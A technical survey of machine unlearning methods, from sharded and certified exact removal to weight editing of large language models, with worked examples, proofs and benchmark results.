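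Transfer learning reduces the accuracy lost to sharding. The developer first trains a network on public data and then adapts a copy of it to each shard, so the copies don't have to learn basic visual features from a few examples. When Bourtoule and colleagues adapted an ImageNet network to CIFAR-100 using ten shards, they lost less than one point of top-5 accuracy and about four points of top-1 accuracy. CIFAR-100 is a different and smaller task, so the result doesn't show that transfer learning would close the gap on ImageNet. The developer can remove the CIFAR-100 pictures with this method, but not the ImageNet pictures that trained the original network.

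The shards' models can also learn from each other. In *IDSISA* (2026), S K, Devarajan and colleagues retrain an affected model partly on its own shard and partly to imitate the outputs of models that were not trained on the deleted data. This improves accuracy but complicates later deletions. Suppose the model for shard 3 learns from the model for shard 8, and a month later somebody deletes a record in shard 8. Retraining only the shard 8 model is not enough, because the record may have influenced the shard 3 model through the outputs it imitated. S K and colleagues therefore track which models were trained on which others' outputs, and retrain every model that the deleted record could have reached. They prove that this keeps deleted records out of the retraining over any series of requests, but each new link can increase the computation needed for later removals.

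*IDSISA* also uses a model trained on the whole dataset to assign records to shards. *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (Kuo, Setlur and colleagues, 2025) points out that if the data determine the shards, removing a record might change them, and the developer would then have to start again. Random assignment avoids this problem.

### Exact removal for fine-tuned language models

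A common objection is that these methods cannot work for large language models. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that exact methods usually need a special training procedure, so they do not apply to models already trained in the ordinary way. The survey *SoK* (2026) adds that more shards reduce the computation needed for each request but give the developer more models to train and maintain. It considers approximate unlearning more practical.

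Several newer methods avoid the problem by removing only data used in fine-tuning, the later stage in which a developer adapts a pretrained model to their own data. They start with an ordinary pretrained model and keep data separate only during fine-tuning, which takes much less compute than pretraining.

*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called S3T. It keeps SISA's shards and slices but leaves the pretrained weights fixed and trains adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to the model's layers. The first adapter learns from slice 1, the second from slices 1 and 2, and so on. To delete a record in slice 3, the developer switches off the third adapter and all later ones. The first two never depended on that record, so the model can stay in use without retraining.

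A deletion from slice 1 would switch off every adapter. S3T therefore trains several versions with the slices in different orders, such as 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. After a deletion from slice 1, the last version still has adapters trained on slices 2, 3 and 4. If the next deletion affects slice 2, the developer switches to the third version, which still has slices 3 and 4. The developer needs to retrain only when some shard has no usable version left.

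On the image collection CIFAR-10, S3T handled 1,000 deletions 2.8 times faster than SISA and 25 times faster than full retraining. However, S3T needs more training at the start. It also gradually loses what it learned from other people's data, because switching off an adapter discards everything that adapter learned. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also fine-tuned language models with up to 13 billion parameters and found that S3T's training scheme performed about as well as ordinary fine-tuning. But they tested deletions on image models, so the evidence for large language models is more about accuracy than about handling a long series of removals.

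Kuo and colleagues go further and fine-tune a separate copy of the model for each person or document. They add up the weight changes from all the copies and apply the total to the original model. To remove a person, they recalculate that person's changes and subtract them. This works because each person's changes were calculated without using anyone else's data, which is also why a point can be subtracted from the stored sums used to fit a straight line.

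Handling 500 requests in a row this way takes about 500 small fine-tuning runs, one per person. Fine-tuning again after each request on the data of everyone who remains would take the equivalent of about 125,000 such runs. The developer needs the person's data one last time to recalculate the changes, and must use the same software and hardware to get exactly the same numbers.

Adding up the weight changes from hundreds of fine-tuned models can ruin the result, because the changes interfere with each other. When Kuo and colleagues combined models fine-tuned on 200 fictional authors, the combined model was no better than the original at answering questions about those authors. Their method, SIFT-Masks, stores a list of the weights changed by fine-tuning on each person's data, and applies only those changes when answering questions about that person. This raised the average probability of the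 correct answer to 99%. Storing the lists for 500 people takes about 16 times as much space as the model, and each question has to be matched to the right person's list.

A developer can also avoid splitting the model. In *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), Abdullah X saves a model's state at intervals during further training and logs the order of the data, the random seeds and the other settings. To remove a record, the developer returns to the last state saved before the record appeared and repeats the training without it. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this gave weights bit-for-bit identical to those from a separate run that left out the deleted records.

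Deleting one record that the model saw early can force the developer to repeat almost all of the training. If nine requested records fall at random points in a single pass through the data, the earliest will on average be a tenth of the way through, so the developer will have to repeat about 90% of the training. The developer must also have kept the log and the saved states from the start.

### Modules that can be dropped

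A language model can also have removable parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several alternative blocks called experts, and a small router chooses which of them process each piece of text. Normally all the experts train together, so data can influence any of them. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained them separately.

Shi and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on public text. For each of seven other collections, including news, computer code and Reddit posts, they trained a new expert while keeping the public expert and all the shared layers fixed. Each expert has its own set of numbers in the router. To remove a collection, the operator deletes its expert and those numbers. When they removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks changed little.

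Training the parts separately can reduce accuracy. A version with four experts averaged 47.8 on a set of benchmarks, while a similar model trained on all the data together scored 51.5 with about twice as much computation and 46.3 with equal computation. The 47.8 includes an optional final step that adjusts the router for all the experts at once. This step lets each expert affect the others' router settings, so a developer who wants exact removal would need to repeat it after each deletion or leave it out, which lowers the average to 46.7.

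*FlexOlmo* works better for a publisher withdrawing its whole archive than for a person who wants one article removed. The article's influence is spread through the news expert, so removing only that article would mean retraining the expert, and training each expert took 50 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The developer could split the news among several experts, but each would then have less data, as in SISA.

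Exact removal becomes harder if the shared layers also change. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to the later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. Keeping the shared layers fixed made the experts much worse, so the researchers let each expert change them and then averaged the results. They aimed to add and upgrade experts, not to delete data. If a developer dropped the mathematics expert, some of its influence would remain in the averaged layers and in the router, which was trained on examples from every subject. Exact removal would require averaging the shared layers again without that expert's version and retraining the router.

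*Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, recommending that developers keep the full average after removing an expert only if they do not need perfect unlearning. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into removable experts within a single model, but still uses an approximate method to clean up the remaining weights after removing them. A removable part therefore does not by itself make the removal exact.

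### When the shared base model also saw the data

All these methods for language models guarantee removal only from the stage of training in which the developer kept the data separate. Suppose a novel is in both a publisher's collection and the web pages used to train the base model. Removing the publisher's expert gives exactly the model that would have existed if the publisher had never contributed, but that model may still quote the novel because the base model learned it from the web.

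Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume that requests concern only the fine-tuning data, and Kuo and colleagues state that their method cannot remove what a pretrained model already knows. Shi and colleagues designed their collections not to overlap with the public data. Their news articles came from the same web crawl as the public text, so they used a classifier to remove the news from the public set. Any articles the classifier missed would still influence the base model after the news expert was removed.

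Copies of deleted data can cause problems even without a shared base model. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) cites evidence that duplicates or near-duplicates of deleted records can preserve a model's behaviour even after exact retraining. A developer would therefore have to search all the training data, including the base model's, for copies before promising that a text has been removed from a model. A company that builds on someone else's model often can't do this because it doesn't have the original training data. If the base model did learn the text, the remaining options are to retrain it, change its weights with an approximate method or filter its answers.

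## Correcting the model at each request with a proven bound on what remains

Exact removal usually needs a model built for it from the start, and one person's request can still mean retraining a large part of that model. An operator can avoid most of this work by adjusting the existing weights to bring them close to those of a retrained model. But the adjusted weights can still reveal that a record was in the training data, as *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) shows. Suppose each training record has a feature that no other record shares. A simple linear model will give that feature a non-zero weight only if the record was in the training data. A correction that shrinks the weight from 0.8 to 0.001 brings the model very close to a retrained one, but anyone who sees that the weight is not zero can tell that the record was there.

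Supporters of certified unlearning therefore want each correction to come with a proof that limits what the corrected model can reveal about the removed data. Mercuri and colleagues consider test results useful but not sufficient where privacy is at stake. A proof covers every way of examining the model, not only the attacks that a tester thought of. For incremental unlearning, the proof has to hold after every request.

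### What the guarantee promises

Certified methods add random noise, so the same request could lead to many different models. Let X be the model the operator publishes after a removal, and Y the model the operator would have published after retraining without the record. X and Y are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[X ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Y ∈ S] + δ, and

Pr[Y ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[X ∈ S] + δ.

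No outcome is more than e^ε times as likely under one procedure as under the other, apart from a small allowance δ. The factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, and about 2.7 when ε is 1. Someone might think it equally likely that the operator removed a record and that the model never saw it. If δ is zero, inspecting the model can raise their confidence in either possibility from 50% to at most 52.5% when ε is 0.1, or 73% when ε is 1. Suriyakumar and Wilson point out in *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (2022) that nobody has settled which value of ε is good enough in practice.

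The formula comes from differential privacy, a standard for training in which no single record has much effect on the result. The operator of a differentially private model could ignore a deletion request, because training without the record would have been almost as likely to produce the same model. But this protection usually reduces accuracy a lot, and it has to cover every record, including those that nobody will ask to delete. Certified removal is a compromise between differential privacy and retraining.

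A certificate does not guarantee that the model still works, because an operator who published random weights after every removal and every retraining would satisfy the definition perfectly.

A guarantee for one removal also weakens over a series of removals. If each removal has an ε of 0.1, the general argument guarantees only an ε of 1 after ten removals, because the ε values add up. A method for handling a series must track this total or stop it from growing.

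### A correction that uses up an error budget

*Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) was among the first papers to treat deletion as a stream of requests, with a correct model required after each one. The researchers had received an email from UK Biobank, a large collection of genetic and medical records, saying that some participants had withdrawn.

Ginart and colleagues' methods were exact and worked for k-means clustering, which sorts records into groups around central points, or centres. One method rounds each centre to the nearest point on a grid. Removing one record from a large group barely moves the group's centre, so the rounded centre usually stays the same. The algorithm checks this and retrains only if the result would change. In tests with 1,000 deletions on six datasets, this method was between 2 and 584 times as fast as retraining after each request. In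 an appendix, they proposed a looser standard that lets the probabilities of the possible results differ from those under retraining by a bounded amount.

Guo and colleagues used a two-sided version of that standard for linear classifiers. Training finds the weights at which the total error is lowest, where the pulls of all the records cancel out. Removing a record leaves an imbalance, and a calculation called a Newton step estimates how far the weights must move to restore the balance:

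new weights = old weights + H⁻¹ × g

Here g is the gradient of the removed record's error, which measures the record's pull on the weights. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that measures the curvature of the error on the remaining data. For the line fitted to (1, 2), (2, 5) and (3, 9) earlier, the slope was 2.786. To remove (3, 9), we use g = 2 × 3 × (3 × 2.786 − 9) = −3.86 and H = 2 × (1² + 2²) = 10. The new slope is 2.786 − 0.386 = 2.4, the same slope that refitting the line to the other two points gives.

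The Newton step gives an exact answer for squared error because that error forms a parabola. The error in logistic regression, a standard method for sorting records into two classes, doesn't, so the step slightly misses the new optimum. This leaves a small gradient, called the residual, whose direction may reveal something about the deleted record. To hide that direction, Guo and colleagues add a random term to the error during the original training. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) stresses that the Newton step provides no certificate without this random term.

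The noise can hide only a limited residual, and the residuals from successive removals add up. The worst-case bound after 50 removals is 50 times the bound for one. The operator therefore keeps a running total and retrains, with fresh noise, when the total would exceed a fixed budget. If the budget is 1.0 and each removal uses 0.02, the operator can make 50 removals, and the next request forces a retraining. Doubling either the noise or ε would double the budget and allow 100 removals, but more noise lowers accuracy and a larger ε weakens protection.

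Some records use more of the budget than others. When Guo and colleagues removed handwritten digits from a classifier, they found that oddly shaped digits had affected the weights much more than typical ones. Removing records together can also use more of the budget than removing them separately. The worst-case bound for ten records is about 100 times the bound for one record if they are removed in a single step, compared with ten times for separate steps, because a single step relies on curvature calculated only once. The actual residuals in the experiments were much smaller than these bounds.

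In the largest test, a classifier trained on a million scene photographs supported more than 10,000 removals before retraining, while its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. At those speeds, 10,000 separate removals take 80 minutes and 10,000 separate retrainings take about two weeks. But an operator who could handle all the requests together would need only one retraining, which takes two minutes and loses no accuracy. For a model this quick to train, the Newton step is worth the loss of five percentage points only if a great many requests must each take effect immediately.

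*Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) shows that when a model has many weights relative to its number of records, one Newton step needs so much noise that the noise damages what the model should keep, even when only one record is removed. Taking two steps greatly reduces the noise required.

### Why the error need not grow

Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, found a way to handle an unlimited series without using up a budget. At each request, the operator does the following:

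1. Delete the record from the dataset and start from the last model.
2. Take a few gradient steps, each of which uses all the remaining data to move the weights towards lower error.
3. Add random noise to a copy of the result and publish the copy.
4. Keep the version without noise as the starting point for the next request.

The proof assumes that the error is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at least as steeply as some parabola in every direction, and so has a single lowest point, the optimum. Let D now be the furthest that one deletion can move this optimum, and suppose that the steps taken at each request multiply the distance to the optimum by a factor r less than 1.

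If the model is a distance E from the old optimum, it is at most E + D from the new one, and the steps reduce this to r(E + D). Suppose E is no more than rD/(1 − r). After the next request, the distance is at most

r × (rD/(1 − r) + D) = rD/(1 − r).

The limit is therefore the same after every request. The table shows the largest possible distance for a model that starts exactly at the optimum.

| After request | r = 0.5 | r = 0.1 |
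|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 D | 0.1 D |
| 2 | 0.75 D | 0.11 D |
| 3 | 0.875 D | 0.111 D |
| 10 | 0.999 D | 0.111 D |
| Limit | D | D/9 |

Each request adds some new error, but the correction steps also shrink the error left over from earlier requests. If each step halves the model's distance from the optimum for the remaining data, four steps leave 1/16 of that distance. When each request adds a distance D, the distance left after the four steps approaches a limit of D/15. A retrained model would be close to the same optimum, so a fixed amount of noise is enough to hide the difference between the corrected model and the retrained one.

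D depends on the size of the dataset, because one record among a million moves the optimum less than one among a thousand. Neel and colleagues assume that the dataset never falls below half its original size, so deletions can continue indefinitely only if new records replace some of the deleted ones, which their method allows.

The operator also has to keep all the remaining data and read it several times for each request. With ε = 1 and ignoring constants, a model with 100 weights and a million records might need 5 steps per request, compared with about 17 to retrain to the same accuracy. This saving is much smaller than the one Guo and colleagues measured for the Newton step.

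### Growing costs and hidden copies

Neel and colleagues call an unlearning method strong if, at a fixed accuracy, the computation needed for each request stays constant or grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of requests. In a weak method, the computation grows faster, for example in proportion to the number of requests or its square. They classify the methods of Ginart and colleagues and of Guo and colleagues as weak.

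They also ask whether the guarantee covers everything the operator keeps or only what the operator publishes. In the procedure above, the saved model without noise may still contain traces of deleted records, which an employee or a thief with access to it might be able to find. Neel and colleagues call a method perfect if it needs no such secret copy. The operator can avoid keeping one by starting each update from the published, noisy model, but then has to take extra steps to recover from the noise.

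The table gives the figures Neel and colleagues calculated, leaving out constants. In it, k is the number of gradient steps at the first request, i is the number of the current request, p is the number of weights and n is the number of records. Excess error is the gap between the published model's error and the lowest possible error on the remaining data.

| Error function | Type of method | Steps for request i | Excess error |
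|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | Strong, with a secret copy | k | p × e^(−k) / (ε²n²) |
| Strongly convex | Strong and perfect | k × log i | p × e^(−k) / (ε²n²) |
| Only convex | Strong, with a secret copy | k | (√p / (εnk))^(2/5) |
| Only convex | Weak, with a secret copy | k × i² | (√p / (εn√k))^(1/2) |

A convex error function may have a flat bottom, where many sets of weights are equally good. One deletion could then move the optimum a long way. Neel and colleagues prevent this by adding a penalty for large weights, which makes the error strongly convex but slightly changes the training problem.

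This greatly increases the computation needed for accuracy. Each additional step reduces the excess error by a constant factor when the error is strongly convex. When it is only convex, the strong method needs 32 times as many steps to cut the excess error to a quarter. The weak method achieves a smaller error on large datasets, but its hundredth request takes 10,000 times as many steps as its first. Neel and colleagues found no perfect method for errors that are only convex.

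### How many deletions a model can absorb

Even a method whose error stays bounded can remove only a limited amount of data before it becomes less accurate on new examples. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) introduced deletion capacity, the largest number of records a method can remove while keeping its expected error on new examples within a set margin, such as 0.01, of the best possible.

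For convex errors, Sekhari and colleagues gave a method that can remove about n/p^(1/4) records, while differential privacy in general guarantees only about n/p^(1/2). With a million records and 10,000 weights, and again ignoring constants, that is 100,000 deletions compared with 10,000. The method can remove more because it uses the records to be deleted and corrects for them specifically. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) later established the exact limits for methods that rely on differential privacy alone.

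Sekhari and colleagues also proved that for some problems no method, including retraining, can remove more than a certain fraction of the data and keep accuracy within the margin. Some of the accuracy lost after many deletions is therefore due to having less data, not to a fault in the unlearning method.

Sekhari and colleagues designed their method for a single batch of requests. Handling requests separately requires calculating and inverting a new Hessian each time, which takes on the order of p³ operations for a model with p weights. Suriyakumar and Wilson invert the Hessian once, store the result and reuse it, which reduces the work for each request to about p² operations. For a model with 1,000 weights, that is about a million operations instead of a billion.

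They tested this by deleting 5,000 images, about 40% of the data, from a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s. Their method was about 2,600 times as fast as retraining and 2,000 times as fast as the earlier Newton method, with little difference in accuracy. But they fixed the noise at 0.01, while their proof requires it to grow with the number of deletions. The results are therefore better evidence of the method's speed than of how much accuracy an operator would lose by adding enough noise for the full guarantee.

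Suriyakumar and Wilson also found a gap in all the approximate guarantees published up to then. Developers often use the training data to choose settings, such as how strongly to penalise large weights. They usually do this by cross-validation, repeatedly leaving out some records and testing the model on them. A deleted record may have influenced the choice of settings, and correcting the weights does not undo that influence.

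In their example, a developer estimates an average and uses cross-validation to decide whether to leave it unchanged or shrink it to zero. Suppose 99 values are −0.01 and one is 100. Because of the outlier, cross-validation chooses to shrink the estimate to 0. Without the outlier, it would choose no shrinking, and the estimate would be −0.01. Removing the outlier with a Newton step doesn't change the shrinkage setting, so the estimate stays at 0. The difference of 0.01 is far larger than the noise, which is on the order of 0.0001. To keep the guarantee, a developer could choose the settings using only data that nobody can ask to delete.

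### Models that also keep learning

Many deployed models learn new tasks between deletions, so an old record influences every later round of training. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, published in June 2026, extends certified removal to this case. Its method penalizes large changes from the previous weights when training on each new task.

The simplest method relies on the model's tendency to partly forget earlier tasks as it learns new ones. The operator doesn't correct the weights, but adds just enough noise to hide what remains of the deleted task. If the error is locally convex, each later task multiplies the bound on the old task's influence by a factor ρ. After five more tasks, the bound falls to about 3% of its initial value if ρ = 0.5, and to about 59% if ρ = 0.9.

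A stronger penalty for changing the weights helps the model retain its old tasks, but it brings ρ closer to 1, so more of a deleted task's influence remains and hiding it takes more noise. Recent tasks are the hardest to hide because there has been little training since to overwrite them.

The more accurate method stores the Hessian for each task and the change in weights that the task caused. When a request arrives, the operator estimates the effect of that change on the weights after training on later tasks, then subtracts that effect. A hybrid method corrects only for tasks learned since the last deletion request. It relies on natural forgetting for older tasks and discards their stored data.

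The experiments divided CIFAR-100 into 30 tasks and trained the last three layers of an image network. The table gives the computation required for one series of requests and the final distance from the retrained weights before adding noise. Both Hessian methods use the same approximation of the Hessian.

| Method | Time | Peak memory | Distance from retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 951 seconds | 932 MB | 0 |
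| Stored Hessians | 269 seconds | 5,679 MB | 0.009 |
| Hybrid | 265 seconds | 2,232 MB | 0.046 |
| Natural forgetting | 261 seconds | 974 MB | 0.084 |

All three methods took less than a third as long as retraining, so the choice among them depends mainly on memory and accuracy. With noise set to meet the guarantee, the Hessian methods kept accuracy close to that of retraining.

The final distance also depended on the order of requests. It was about half as large when each request covered only tasks learned since the previous deletion as when the same deletions arrived in a mixed order. An operator can't control the order in which customers ask, so the mixed order is the more realistic test for privacy requests.

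### Can the proofs cover neural networks?

The main objection to certified unlearning is that most of the proofs assume a convex error, which neural networks don't have. A network's error surface has many valleys. Removing a record may make a different valley the best one, or retraining may end up in another, and a small correction to the old weights would not reach it. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) notes that all the earlier theoretical work it cites on certified unlearning assumes convexity. Its own argument should extend to a network if the new optimum stays in the same valley and the error is strongly convex there. Whether transformers, the networks behind most language models, meet these conditions is an open question.

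The size of the Hessian is a separate problem. For a network with a million weights, it has a trillion entries, which would take about four terabytes to store. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation*, consider such calculations impractical for large models and frequent requests.

Guo and colleagues avoid both problems by certifying removal only from the last layer, a linear classifier that makes predictions from features computed by the rest of the network. If the operator trains the feature network only on public data that nobody will ask to remove, only the classifier needs correcting. If the training data is private, the operator can train the feature network with differential privacy and apply the Newton step to the last layer.

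On photographs of house numbers, the combination reached 71.2% accuracy at an ε of about 0.1 while allowing for ten removals, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy. Each removal took 0.27 seconds, while retraining took more than an hour and a half. This is a stronger case for certified removal than the scene classifier, because retraining was slow.

Another approach changes the network so that the convex proofs apply. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) replaces part of the network with a linear approximation and reports competitive accuracy after removing a tenth of CIFAR-10 or a whole class. The method can also use a similar dataset when the operator no longer has the original. The certificate applies to the partly linear network, so a developer with an ordinary network would have to convert it first.

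*The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* allows non-convex errors, provided the weights stay within a limited region, but its bounds are much less useful for such errors. If the error curves downwards in some direction, ρ exceeds 1, and the bound on a deleted task's influence grows with each new task. At ρ = 1.11, the bound would be more than 20 times as large after 30 tasks. The guarantee would still hold, but the noise needed to meet it could ruin the model.

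*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) gives the most general approach so far, which doesn't require convexity. It continues training on the retain set, limits the size of the weights or updates, and adds noise at every step. The limits keep the possible starting models from being too far apart, and the noise gradually hides the remaining difference. Earlier methods for non-convex losses set the noise according to how quickly the gradient can change, which is hard to calculate for a modern network. One version of the new method needs only about 12 steps when δ is one in 100,000, although using fewer steps may mean adding more noise at each one.

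That noise can severely reduce accuracy. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) adds the noise to one part of the weight space at a time to limit this loss. Its definition of unlearning covers a single forget set. With a series of requests, each would add another round of noise, so accuracy after one removal is not enough to judge how the method would perform after fifty.

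Noisy training also requires the retain set, which an operator may no longer have. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, show that the trained model and the forget set are not always enough to unlearn correctly. For example, a model that stores only the average of its training data stores 5 whether the data are 2 and 8 or 2, 5 and 8. Removing the 8 should change the average to 2 in the first case and 3.5 in the second, but the model and the request are the same in both. The model would also need to store the number of values. Radić and colleagues conclude that models may have to retain more information about their training data than usual to forget parts of it later.

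## Editing the weights of large models at each request

Most developers train large models without preparing for removal requests, which rules out most exact methods and makes a certificate hard to obtain. When a request arrives, the developer can still train the model a little further on a loss that makes it worse at whatever it should forget. This works on any network and takes little compute, but it doesn't prove that the data or knowledge is gone.

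The main argument for editing the weights is that it takes much less computation than retraining. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lee, Mai and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of about 150,000 GPU-hours to retrain Stable Diffusion 2, a widely used image generator. *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* removes a picture from an earlier version of that generator with 35 updates to the weights. *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds that the developer may no longer have access to the original data because of expired access rights, privacy or copyright. An output filter needs no training data either, but it offers no protection once the developer releases the weights.

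Without a proof, developers have to rely on test results. Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* that their editing method is not a certified way to delete data and is not enough by itself for legal compliance.

### Three ways to make a model forget an answer

Language models produce text one token at a time. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss −log p, where p is the probability of the token that actually comes next. Gradient ascent adjusts the weights to increase this loss on the forget set.

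The loss has no upper limit, because −log p keeps growing as the token's probability p approaches zero. The gradient with respect to the token's score has size 1 − p, so it is only 0.01 when p is 0.99 but rises to 0.99 when p falls to 0.01. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest after the model has already forgotten the token, which can damage anything else that depends on the same weights.

Gao and colleagues tried editing the weights of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, at each request. They used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors, and made three requests covering 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors. After the first request, the model still had 75% accuracy on the questions it was supposed to forget. After the second, its accuracy on questions about real authors and world facts was zero.

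Another option is to train the model to answer questions about the deleted material with "I don't know" or a random answer. This is ordinary training towards a target, so the loss cannot fall below zero. But the model may learn to refuse other questions too. Belieni and colleagues removed ten TOFU authors from Llama-3.2-1B, two at a time, and measured utility on the retained authors, real authors and world facts. With refusal training, utility fell from 0.60 to 0.25 after the second request and 0.04 after the third.

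Negative preference optimisation (NPO) limits the push of gradient ascent. It comes from preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) leaves out the preferred answer and treats the text to be forgotten as the rejected one. Let r be the probability the model now gives that text, divided by the probability a fixed reference model gives it. The loss, averaged over the forget set, is

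(2/β) × log(1 + r^β),

where β is a positive setting. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits NPO's stability to this loss having a lower bound, which here is zero. Differentiating the loss shows that NPO multiplies the push of gradient ascent by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). The table gives this multiplier as the model forgets.

| Probability relative to the reference (r) | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 1 | NPO, β = 0.1 |
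|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

With β = 1, NPO has almost stopped lowering the text's probability by the time the text is a hundred times less likely than before. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) notes that NPO becomes gradient ascent as β approaches zero, and uses β = 0.9 in its experiments.

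NPO limits how much each edit changes the model, but not the total change over a series of requests. Each new request covers new text, for which r is still about 1, so the updates start again at full strength.

None of these three losses includes anything the model should keep. Developers therefore usually add a second term:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss,

where λ sets the balance. The retain loss may be the ordinary training loss on retained examples, or a penalty for giving different probabilities from a reference model on those examples. In Gao and colleagues' test, adding retained data to gradient ascent delayed the collapse by one request. The model still had 66% accuracy on real authors after the second request, but zero after the third.

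Retained data also mainly protect performance on the material they cover. Gao and colleagues point out that if these data represent only part of the original training data, performance on the missing parts declines significantly. A developer who no longer has most of the original data can't easily fix this, so several newer methods restrict how the weights can change.

### Removing the harmful part of an update

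One restriction is projection, which removes the part of an update that lies along a protected direction. Suppose the update to two weights is (3, 4) and the protected direction is (1, 0). The part along that direction is (3, 0), so the developer applies only (0, 4).

Projecting the update protects particular inputs. A unit in a network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds the results. If some text produces the inputs (5, 0), the full update changes the unit's output by 3 × 5 + 4 × 0 = 15, while the projected update doesn't change it. For the inputs (0, 2), both updates change the output by 8. The developer can therefore edit the model's response to one text without changing its response to another.

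Belieni and colleagues' method, COP, uses projection to protect earlier deletions. After each request, it records the main directions of the inputs that each layer receives when the model processes the forget set, then removes those directions from all later updates. This stops later edits from restoring the deleted text. It also stops them from suppressing the text further, which would reduce accuracy for no benefit. COP projects the retain term too, because training on retained examples could restore deleted material.

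The table shows results for Llama-3.2-1B after five requests. Overlap measures how much of the original wording remains in the model's answers about deleted authors. Before any removal, utility was 0.60 and overlap was 0.83.

| Update | Utility without COP | Utility with COP | Overlap without COP | Overlap with COP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Refusals | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
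| NPO | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Without COP, gradient ascent and refusals show low overlap because the model has stopped working, so the low overlap is not evidence of good forgetting. COP prevents that collapse but adds little to NPO here. On the 3-billion-parameter version, COP raised NPO's final utility from 0.46 to 0.57, but overlap also rose from 0.21 to 0.33. With 20 real people in five requests, NPO's utility was the same with and without COP, but COP reduced overlap from 0.12 to 0.04. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

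COP can also run out of directions to edit, because each request adds up to 256 protected directions per layer. A layer with 2,048 inputs has only 2,048 independent directions, so eight requests that each used the full 256 would leave it impossible to edit. Recording fewer directions allows more requests but protects each earlier deletion less well. The method also doesn't fully cover paraphrases of deleted text, which can produce inputs outside the recorded directions.

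*Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) also protects earlier deletions, but its method, ONPO, stores gradients instead of layer inputs. It projects each NPO update away from the main directions of the gradients from earlier requests. On TOFU, ONPO balanced forgetting and utility better than gradient ascent or ordinary NPO. Gradients take more space to store. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, one gradient has about 4.2 million numbers, while one of COP's directions has 2,048.

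FG-OrIU, the face-recognition method of Feng and colleagues, protects the classes that remain. It finds the main directions of the network's features for the classes being removed and for those being kept. A loss term pushes the features of the removed classes out of their old directions. The method also limits weight updates to directions used by the removed classes, then removes any component along the directions of the remaining classes. It trains only extra weights, equal to 1.28% of the total, and merges them into the network after each request.

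After all four removal requests, the network recognised none of the 80 removed people, and its accuracy on the other 20 had risen from 74% to 81%. Part of the gain probably came from having fewer people to tell apart. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, accuracy on the last 20 classes was 92.1%, down from 92.8% originally, and accuracy on removed classes never exceeded 0.3%.

Feng and colleagues also trained a new final layer on all 100 people, keeping the rest of the network fixed. Networks edited by earlier methods regained 15% to 70% of their original accuracy on the removed people, while theirs regained almost none. They call the forgetting irreversible, but the test doesn't show what further training of the whole network could recover.

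### An adapter that switches on when needed

O3, a method from Gao and colleagues, needs no retained data because it leaves the original weights unchanged. It trains an adapter to produce refusals or random answers to questions about deleted material, and a detector sets the adapter's strength for each question.

The low-rank adapter adds the product of two narrow tables, A and B, to a table of weights W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together contain only 65,536 when A has eight columns and B has eight rows. All requests in the series share one adapter. To stop a new request from undoing the previous one, the training loss penalizes A's new columns for pointing in the same directions as its previous ones.

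After each request, O3 also trains a detector to recognise text like the forget set. When a question arrives, the detectors for all the requests examine it, and the highest result sets a weight w between 0 and 1. For an input h, a layer then computes

Wh + w × ABh.

The user gets the original model's answer when w is close to zero and the full effect of the adapter when w is close to one.

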